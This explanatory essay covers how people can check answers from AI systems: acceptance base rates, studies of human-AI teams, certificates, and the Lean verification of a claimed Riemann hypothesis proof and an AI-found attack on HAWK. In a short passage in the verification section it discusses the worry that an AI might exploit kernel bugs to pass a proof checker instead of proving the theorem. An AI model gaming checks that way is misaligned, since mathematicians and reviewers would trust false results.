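An AI system can produce thousands of proposals for one problem, and the more unusual they are, the fewer will probably work. Suppose 1 in 1,000 is right, and an expert who checks them accepts 90% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, the expert accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 accepted proposals, or about 8%, are right.

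This expert judges 99% of proposals correctly. If the expert checked proposals from experienced colleagues, and one in five of those was right, about 96% of the accepted ones would be right. But even if an expert has a good record with colleagues' work, their approval may be weak evidence that a proposal from an unfamiliar source is right.

The expert may also be easier to fool with unfamiliar work. Tao has observed that polished AI proofs can make hard steps look routine, which suggests that more wrong proposals would get through. If the expert accepted 10% of the wrong proposals instead of 1%, fewer than 1 in 100 accepted proposals would be right.

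Even so, the check is a useful first filter, since it cuts the proposals to examine from 100,000 to 1,089 and loses only ten of the right ones. Suppose a second expert, with the same error rates but independent mistakes, checks what is left. That expert would accept 81 right proposals and about 10 wrong ones, so 89% of the final list would be right. If the second expert made exactly the same mistakes as the first, only 8% of the list would be right, as before. Repeated mistakes are a particular risk when one AI model checks another's work, because Kim and colleagues found that models share mistakes.

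When right answers are this rare, getting better at recognizing them helps very little. An expert who accepted every right proposal, but still accepted 1% of the wrong ones, would raise the share of right answers on the list only from 8% to 9%. Accepting just 0.1% of the wrong ones would raise it to 47%, and accepting 0.01% would raise it to 90%. Few human referees could reject wrong answers that reliably across thousands of polished arguments, but a proof assistant such as Lean can when people have stated the problem in its formal language.

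## What happens when people and AI systems solve problems together?

On average, a person working with an AI does better than the person alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by pooling results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together.

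Hedges' *g* measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By this measure, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. The second comparison is the test for complementarity.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
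| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 of the 370 results, but the results for creative tasks were significantly better than those for decisions. Results differed much more clearly by whether the person or the AI was stronger.

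Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with a study that used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, people chose the right answer in about 60% of their disagreements with the AI over hotel reviews and about 86% over birds. Vaccaro and colleagues say this is probably because people who know a subject better than the AI also know better when to trust it.

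In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the average mostly reflects how well people take advice. It also leaves out problems that either the person or the AI could not attempt alone, because the review needed a separate score for each.

### Newer models and better experiments

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 review were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI. It uses AI agents to find, select and read studies, and to update the results as new studies appear. The October 2026 version draws on 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

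The new estimate's margin of error overlaps with the old one's, so the new estimate is not good evidence that the shortfall has grown. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though that is only a correlation. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which usually appear long after the models they test.

Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers design the experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers included in the 2024 review. In a typical experiment, people answered about 30 questions in a single session, with no practice, and were never told which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with that feedback.

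When people saw the AI's explanations and also learned the right answers, the human-AI combinations were 0.30 ahead of the better of the two alone. When people saw explanations but never learned the answers, the combinations were 0.31 behind. The 0.30 lead is uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero, and none of the experiments deliberately varied whether people learned the answers. But the pattern makes sense, because people can't learn which explanations to trust if they never find out when the AI was wrong.

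Conversation with a model may also help people solve problems. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. Working alone, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 39%. With either model, the pairs did better than both the people alone and the model alone. People improved even on questions that the model could not answer by itself.

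Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to 1,621 people in an older study, who received an AI's advice and explanations but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Overall, those with advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain available from always picking the right side. The two datasets also differ in their questions and AI systems, so dialogue may not fully explain the contrast. But a person in a conversation can ask a model to explain a term or redo a step, and may get useful help even from one that would have answered the question wrong.

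Some people are better than others at solving problems with AI, and they are not always the best at solving problems alone. Riedl and Weidmann found that people whose prompts showed more awareness of what information the model had performed better when working with it, but they did no better when working alone.

### A word game played in relay

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to Hong and Page's relay. Players try to find a hidden word, such as "compass" or "satellite". After each guess, they see a score for how close its meaning is to the hidden word's. The score comes from Word2Vec, software that represents each word as a list of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. The hidden word itself scores about 202 points, but the players do not know the maximum.

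Each player makes ten guesses, and the next player sees the best guess and its score. A game has ten rounds, or 100 guesses. The researchers ran about 200 games in each of these main conditions:

- 210 people played in human-only relays, with a different person in each round.
- 179 people each played all ten rounds of a game alone.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from June 2025, played every round.
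- 114 people shared games with Gemini, and chance decided who played each round. The people did not know that an AI might be playing.

A group's performance was its best score in each round, averaged over all rounds. The hybrid groups did best, followed by the human-only relays, the people playing alone, and Gemini. Li, Marjieh and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, both alone and mixed with Gemini.

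| Players | Average score | Different words per 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| People and Gemini | 87.76 | 58 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.83 | 37 |
| Gemini | 65.25 | 37 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.08 | 29 |

Having a second AI model take about half of Gemini's rounds added 7.6 points, while having people take them added 22.5. The second model did not widen the range of words, which fits the evidence that models from different companies often produce similar ideas.

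The AI-only groups got stuck, as Hong and Page's model predicts for similar solvers. In games where the hidden word was "compass", their guesses clustered around a few topics, such as musical instruments. Li, Marjieh and colleagues used another model to classify the players' strategies. By its classification, in 99% of its rounds Gemini stayed close to the word it had received, even when that word had a poor score. People tended to try something unrelated when the score was low and to stay nearby when it was high. Raising Gemini's temperature did not help, nor did showing it every earlier guess or letting its copies pass on written advice.

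In the hybrid groups, Gemini scored much higher than it did in games with copies of itself, because people gave it starting words that it would not have reached on its own. The people did about as well as those in human-only relays, so the hybrid groups' lead over the human-only ones probably came from Gemini's rounds, in which it searched thoroughly around the words that people had found.

The hybrid groups led mostly because they found good words sooner. They moved ahead early, but the human-only relays improved sharply around the seventh and eighth rounds and had caught up by the end. Gemini working alone stopped improving after the fifth round. The performance measure was an average over all rounds, so it favored groups that found good words early. A team with time for all 100 guesses would have ended up with about as good a word without the AI.

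The relay also depended on a true score after every guess, so the experiment satisfied Hong and Page's oracle assumption by design. It shows that people and an AI can get each other unstuck when they have a reliable score, but it didn't test what they would do without one.

Gemini was also the weakest player in this game, so the result fits the earlier pattern in which human-AI combinations do well when the people are stronger. Its main weakness, staying near a bad hint, may not be a lasting feature of AI. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) report in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* that groups of people also explore more when members copy only part of one another's solutions. A newer model or a better prompt might lead an AI to do the same.

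### Do members need to understand one another?

The players in the word game exchanged only a word and a number. Colleagues usually also try to understand one another's work, which is harder if one of them reasons in an unfamiliar way. In *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026) simulated how much this matters, using simple search programs instead of people or language models.

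Groups of 2 to 16 programs tried to get the highest score on 30 mathematical tasks. Specialists could interpret the actions of few other members, while generalists could interpret those of many. The researchers also varied how much of a decision's full range a program could move through in one step. For groups of eight, the two extremes compared as follows.

| Largest change in one step | Nobody understands anyone else | Everybody understands everybody |
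|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.956 | 0.896 |
| 1% | 0.937 | 0.873 |
| 0.1% | 0.628 | 0.674 |

When steps are tiny, understanding the other programs helps a program tell which direction leads upwards. When steps are larger, each program it understands adds more decisions to consider, which makes the search harder. With steps of 1%, groups without mutual understanding found better solutions but took 76 steps, compared with 59 for groups with it.

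The type of task mattered too. Groups with more mutual understanding were better at generating solutions, choosing among them and coordinating. When members judged the same solution differently and had to negotiate, groups did better with mostly specialists and a few generalists to mediate between them.

In this model, an AI whose steps nobody can follow may still be useful to a group that searches widely. But a formula again supplies the scores, so the programs never have to judge whether another program's strange proposal is any good.

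### Working without a score

Scientists proposing a theory have no score to show them whether they are improving as they work. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compares 73 social scientists with 25 language models on the same problem. Each had to predict which features of an academic paper, such as the share of women among its authors, are associated with whether it discusses racial or gender inequality, and propose a theory that explained why. Some questions were about single features and others about how two features combine.

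The researchers then compared the predictions with patterns that a statistical analysis had found in a large set of papers. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and random guessing averages 0.

| Prediction | Average scientist | Average model | All scientists combined | All models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
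| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The average model did at least as well as the average scientist on three of the four tasks, and both were at chance on the fourth. But combining the scientists' predictions usually helped more than combining the models', even with groups of equal size, because the scientists disagreed with one another more. The combined scientists were clearly ahead of the combined models on single features for race, but the other differences between them could be due to chance.

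People and models also overlooked some of the same things. The share of women among a paper's authors was one of the best predictors of whether it discussed race, but only 18 of the 98 participants chose it. A group of people and models would probably have missed it too.

The study also shows how hard it is to recognise a good theory by reading it. Two senior academics, who did not know who had written each theory, preferred the models' theories to the scientists', and so did an AI judge. The models' explanations were two to three times as long as the scientists' and had more causal steps. Across theories from both sources, the AI judge gave higher ratings to those with more steps, but their predictions were no more accurate. A research group that chose theories by how impressive they looked would tend to pick more elaborate ones without getting better predictions.

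After seeing the actual patterns, the models rewrote their theories more than the scientists did. The scientists made bigger changes when their predictions had been further off, but the size of a model's changes was almost unrelated to how wrong its predictions had been. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues suggest that several people and one strong AI might form a better team than people alone, AI systems alone, or one person with many AI systems. Their main experiment compared people with models and did not test mixed teams.

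*The Cybernetic Teammate* tested mixed teams on real product development at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In 2024, 791 employees spent a day working on a problem from their own business unit, alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts rated the proposals without knowing how people had produced them.

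| Who worked on the proposal | Quality compared with one person without AI | Estimated chance of a top-tenth rating |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

When people worked with AI, adding a second person barely raised the average quality of proposals. Pairs may have been more likely than individuals to produce outstanding proposals, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

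One possible reason is that the AI made the two partners less different. Without it, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff market-oriented ones, but this difference disappeared among people working alone with the AI. Their proposals were more balanced, but they had less to gain from a colleague in another department.

The AI improved people's ideas but apparently not their ability to choose among them. Everyone had to produce five ideas and develop one. Pairs without AI chose the idea that evaluators rated highest about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for those with AI and 20% for a random choice. The people with AI still developed better ideas because all five of theirs were better to begin with. The paper suggests that the AI may have flattered people about their early ideas, or that people thought less deeply about ideas they had not worked out themselves.

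The experiment did not test the AI working alone. The AI wrote more than three-quarters of the sentences in many of the proposals from people who used it, so it might have done nearly as well without their help.

### Doctors and AI

Medical studies more often test the AI alone as well, and its score is often hard to beat. In a trial with 70 clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate* tested a system designed to have the clinician and the AI make separate diagnoses before the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, although its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant.

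According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians in an earlier diagnostic experiment (2024) scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies that tested clinicians alone, AI alone, and clinicians with AI, and found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone.

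Combining human and AI opinions by a fixed rule may work better than asking one party to weigh the other's. Berger and colleagues write that complementarity is well documented when independent judgements are combined statistically. One medical example is Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. With a fixed rule, a doctor doesn't have to decide, case by case, whether to give up their own diagnosis.

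Doctors can also add something when the task is to write rather than to choose. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Thirty healthcare professionals rated their medical validity, and an estimated 85% of the scores for physician-revised AI drafts were 4 or higher, compared with 65% for explanations by physicians alone and 53% for those by the AI alone. The AI was no better than the physicians here, and they could fix the weak parts of a draft instead of having to accept or reject all of it.

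### When the AI is far stronger

Many of these experiments used models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are far behind the leading systems of late 2026. Better models should make people less useful as judges of finished answers, because people must make fewer mistakes themselves to improve on a more accurate AI.

People might remain useful for longer as a source of different ideas, but not on every task. In the theory-building study, all 73 scientists combined scored 0.348 on pairs of features for race, while the average single model scored 0.400. People helped in the word game because Gemini kept searching in the wrong place, and they would help less if a model changed direction when its search was failing. Repeating the relay with a current leading model would test this directly.

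The experiments also leave out some of what people do, because the researchers choose the problem and decide what counts as success. Liam Price contributed almost nothing to the proof about primitive sets, but he chose the problem and sent the result to someone who could find experts. An experiment with a fixed question and a final score cannot measure either of these.

Even a much weaker partner can add a few answers that the AI misses, as long as the group can reliably tell when the partner is right.

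## When can an answer be checked without following how it was found?

A proof assistant such as Lean can reject wrong proofs more reliably than a referee because it tests whether each written step obeys a fixed rule, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the step. A referee tries to follow the author's reasoning and may miss an error in a step that looks routine. Many other kinds of answer can be checked in a similar way, often with far less work than it took to find them.

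The number 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. Someone who doesn't know them can try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes, and will succeed on the 169th attempt, with 1,009. Once both factors are known, checking them takes only one multiplication: 1,009 × 1,013 = 1,022,117.

The gap between the work of finding a number's prime factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the method taught in schools takes 90,000 one-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Finding those primes by dividing the product by one prime after another would take more than 10²⁹⁶ divisions. Published methods are much faster, but they still take vastly more work than the multiplication.

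The multiplication also doesn't depend on where the factors came from. A person might have found 1,009 by division, and an AI system by a lucky guess or a method nobody understands, but if the product is right, so are the factors. Mathematicians could likewise accept the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture because anyone could put the three points into the formulas and see that all three give the same output.

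### Certificates

A certificate is extra information given with an answer that lets anyone check the answer by a short, fixed procedure. If a computer reports only that 1,022,117 is not prime, a sceptic has to trust it or repeat the search. If it also supplies the factor 1,009, the sceptic can check the claim with one division.

Some certificates show that an answer is the best possible. Suppose a workshop has 100 boards and 80 hours of labour. A table takes 2 boards and 1 hour and earns €50, while a chair takes 1 board and 1 hour and earns €40. Choosing the most profitable mix is a linear programme, a problem in which both the goal and the limits are weighted sums.

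An AI system proposes making 20 tables and 60 chairs. The plan uses 40 + 60 = 100 boards and 20 + 60 = 80 hours, so it is possible, and it earns €1,000 + €2,400 = €3,400. This doesn't yet show whether another plan would earn more.

To settle this, the system also supplies two prices, €10 per board and €30 per hour. At these prices, the inputs for a table are worth 2 × 10 + 30 = €50, and those for a chair are worth 10 + 30 = €40. Each product earns exactly what its inputs are worth, so no plan can earn more than the total value of the available boards and hours, which is 100 × 10 + 80 × 30 = €3,400. The proposed plan earns that amount, so it is the best one.

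Mathematicians call the search for such prices the dual problem. In general, the inputs for each product must be worth at least what the product earns, and the total value of the stock must equal the profit of the proposed plan. Every linear programme that has a best solution also has prices that prove it is the best. The check is longer with thousands of products, but it still uses only multiplication and addition.

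NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check reasonably fast. "Reasonably fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does this number have a factor between 2 and 1,010?" is such a question, and for 1,022,117 the certificate is 1,009. The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can also answer every NP question reasonably fast. Most computer scientists expect that it can't.

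The definition covers only "yes" answers. Suppose a courier has to visit 50 towns and return to the first, and someone asks whether a round trip of less than 2,000 km exists. If it does, the route is the certificate, because anyone can add up the distances. If it doesn't, there are about 3 × 10⁶² possible round trips to rule out. Software can often rule them out for a particular map, but nobody knows a kind of certificate that is short for every map. The same is true of many claims that something doesn't exist or that a solution is the best possible.

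A group that is stuck sometimes only needs to know that a new answer is better than its current one, even if it can't tell whether the answer is the best. If an AI system proposes a new route for the courier, the group can check that it is shorter than the current one by adding up the distances. Hong and Page's oracle assumption is nearly true for problems like this, and the group can use a solver whose methods it doesn't understand at all.

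### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Few theorems have a certificate as short as a pair of factors. A proof can serve as a certificate if it leaves nothing to the reader's judgement, but proofs in journals skip steps that a specialist can fill in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

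One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. Formally, for any whole numbers *a* and *b*, if *a* = 2*j* and *b* = 2*k* for some whole numbers *j* and *k*, then *a* + *b* = 2*m* for some whole number *m*. The proof gives *j* + *k* as *m* and cites an earlier theorem, that 2*j* + 2*k* = 2(*j* + *k*). The kernel, a small program inside Lean, looks up the cited theorem and confirms that it applies here and that the result is exactly what the statement requires. If the proof had given *j* × *k* instead, the kernel would have rejected it.

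The rest of Lean can be unreliable without doing any harm, because every proof has to pass the kernel before it counts. This applies to steps found by Lean's automatic search commands and to proofs written partly or entirely by an AI system. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, adds that trusting one piece of software is risky, so Lean's developers recommend also exporting proofs and running several independent checkers on them.

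New proofs can build on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics. According to Hales, it holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code from over 700 contributors. The main drawback of formal proofs used to be the labour of writing them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026 AI systems began doing this work on a large scale. Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Anthropic says the proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib.

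### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a complex number *s* with a real part above 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and it extends in one natural way to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If true, this would limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

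On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. He published only Lean code, with no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

According to Maier, Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. It is based on a method for a simpler version of the problem, which relies on functions that are zero many times over at the same point. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this behavior. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate this behavior with a long chain of "theta lifts", an advanced construction in number theory. He first said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but later said that this was a joke. The real figure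 was about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

A team of referees would need years to check even 60,000 pages. But one day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

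The statement answers four questions that Kevin Buzzard, who works at Imperial College London, had published nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He recommends asking them about any Lean proof, particularly one that an AI system wrote:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

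Software can deal with most of the last three, but the first needs a person who understands the mathematics.

### Is it the right statement?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, because a false statement is meaningful.

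That mistake would eventually be noticed, since nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If someone wrote "for some numbers" instead of "for all numbers", the proof would take one line, because 1³ + 1³ is not 1³. The kernel would accept it, and a careless reader might think Lean had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem.

Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis also had a gap. It excluded the trivial zeros but not the point *s* = 1, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recall in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In ordinary mathematics, the zeta function has no value at that point, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so developers assign arbitrary values to meaningless expressions, such as 1/0 = 0. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, another mathematician, noticed that nobody knew what value this convention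 gave the zeta function at 1. If it had been 0, the function would have had a zero with real part 1, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes.

Loeffler and Stoll then worked out that the value was about −0.977, so the first version had been correct by luck. Mathlib's statement now explicitly excludes *s* = 1. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

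Alpöge's code proves this statement, which was already in Mathlib. That was an advantage, because experts had examined the wording before anyone had this proof to defend. The code also proves four related theorems, including versions for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that resembles the zeta function. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* prints all the statements and shows what each condition excludes. Two of them would be false if they said "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0", because they would then include zeros that don't lie on the critical line.

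A person therefore has to read only about twenty lines instead of 17 million. These lines depend on definitions, such as that of the zeta function, but here the definitions come from Mathlib, where people have reviewed them.

The statement isn't always so short. Buzzard describes a formal proof by the AI company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI system, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is evidence because leaving a group off the list would make the theorem false. But it is weaker than a reading by experts, since some errors in the definitions could leave a theorem that is true but isn't the intended one.

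Readers also have to compare the formal statement with the claims in the accompanying paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 results with code, the Lean files did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code always stated the main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

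Even when the formal and written statements match, the formal proof may take a different route from the written one. Checking the formal proof then doesn't show whether the written argument is sound. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written argument. Alpöge avoided this problem by not publishing a written proof.

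### Does the code prove it?

The second step, compiling the code, takes a powerful machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program from damaging the rest of the computer, and soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

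Dozens of people compiled the code for the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and got the same proof file. One of them, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician Andrew Sutherland, records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors.

The third question is necessary because code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. For example, a project might define its own zeta function that always equals 1. That function has no zeros, so the "Riemann hypothesis" would be trivially true. A project can also declare new axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and one of these could be the theorem itself.

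To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate "challenge" file that contained the statements and drew only on Mathlib. A tool called comparator then compared the challenge with the theorems in Alpöge's code. According to Lean's documentation, comparator guarantees that a theorem proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and has passed the kernel. This guarantee depends on, among other things, a working sandbox and a correct kernel. A second, independent tool made the same comparison. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte.

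The fourth question became more pressing during 2026. Breitner, who works on Lean, explains that AI systems had become very good at finding bugs, and that people discovered a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some began to worry that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen a system try this unless somebody asked it to, but he spent part of a summer's leave working on a safer checker, con-leche.

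Checkers written by different programmers in different programming languages are unlikely to contain the same bug, but they could still share a flaw in the logic they all implement. Con-leche addresses this with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. It accepted all of Alpöge's proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. By Maier's account, Alpöge's notes on finding the proof cover almost six weeks.

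Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its job was to run fixed programs, which other people could run without it. The checks would have been weaker if they had relied on the model's opinion of its own work.

A few slow checks were unfinished when the communities made their announcement. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six kernels he ran had accepted it by November 26.

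Williams writes that the original proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug. People could also have misread the statement, but this is unlikely because it is a line of Mathlib that experts had already corrected once. Explaining the proof is a separate task. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that still leaves out a key bound.

### Breaking a signature scheme

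People can also check some discoveries outside pure mathematics this way. HAWK is a digital signature scheme in which the owner of a secret key signs messages and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signatures. It is secure only if nobody can work out the secret key, or an equivalent one, from the public key. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it had reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Many people saw it as a successor to an earlier scheme, Falcon, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of conference slides.

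Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported on July 28 that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. The model took 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing.

A HAWK public key describes a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker has to find a hidden structure in it. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry of this grid could reduce the problem to one of half the size. That would halve the scheme's security in bits, where each bit doubles an attacker's work. Straznickas and Weis (2026) describe how the new attack finds such a symmetry. The symmetry corresponds to the shortest vector in another grid that anyone can construct from public information, and existing methods can find that vector.

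The attack reduces the work for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸ (The Hacker News, 2026), a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic also published code that tries the attack on fresh keys. Sceptics can generate a new pair of keys, give the program only the public one, and see whether it returns a secret key that produces valid signatures. HAWK's own verification procedure checks the signatures, so the test doesn't depend on how the model found the attack.

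This test can't cover the larger versions, because breaking them would still take far too much computing. For those, cryptographers had to read the mathematical argument and assess the estimates of how much work the attack needs. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company's newsletter, reports that an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours and that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme after about 17 hours. The designers had a head start, since Anthropic's announcement thanked them for helping to verify the result. Van Gent and Pulles had also already worked out what such a symmetry would let an attacker do, which must also have sped up the checking.

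HAWK has the same asymmetry as the courier's route. A working attack is a certificate that a scheme is weak, but nobody knows a comparable certificate that a scheme like HAWK is strong. Two years without a successful attack were some evidence of strength, but they couldn't rule out an attack that no expert had thought of. A solver with unfamiliar methods is especially useful for finding attacks, because most of its failed ideas waste only computing time and a successful one is easy to recognise.

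### Goals that nobody can state exactly

These checks all need a goal that someone can state exactly, such as a product of 1,022,117 or a signature that the public key accepts. Even an exact goal may be the wrong one. Suppose a table in the workshop takes two hours to make, not the one hour assumed in the problem. The plan for 20 tables and 60 chairs then needs 100 hours, and the workshop has only 80. The certificate is still valid, but only for the problem as stated.

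People could be confident about the goal with the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had agreed on what it meant for more than 150 years. A city council that wants a better transport plan has no agreed definition of "better". It could ask for the plan with the shortest average journey, and a solver might even prove that its plan was the best by that measure. But the plan might shorten the average by cutting buses to outlying districts, which a human planner would have known not to suggest. An AI system with unfamiliar methods may be more likely to find such loopholes because it may not share people's unstated expectations.

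The council could add a rule about outlying districts, and more rules as it noticed other problems. Each would bring the formal goal closer to what people want, but no kernel could confirm that the list was complete. For a medical diagnosis or a theory of why a language died out, it is hard even to begin a formal statement.

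## What can people do when no mechanical check exists?

Most questions in science, medicine and policy allow only indirect checks. For example, a doctor can test a diagnosis by starting the treatment it implies and seeing whether the patient recovers. Such checks are weaker than mechanical ones, and the most trustworthy are usually slow.

### Testing what follows from an answer

A lab test can show whether a drug reduces scarring in liver cells, regardless of who suggested it. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He picked two based on the literature and his own experience, and Google DeepMind's AI system Co-Scientist picked three. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit in tests on live human liver cells, while two of the AI's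 picks blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate.

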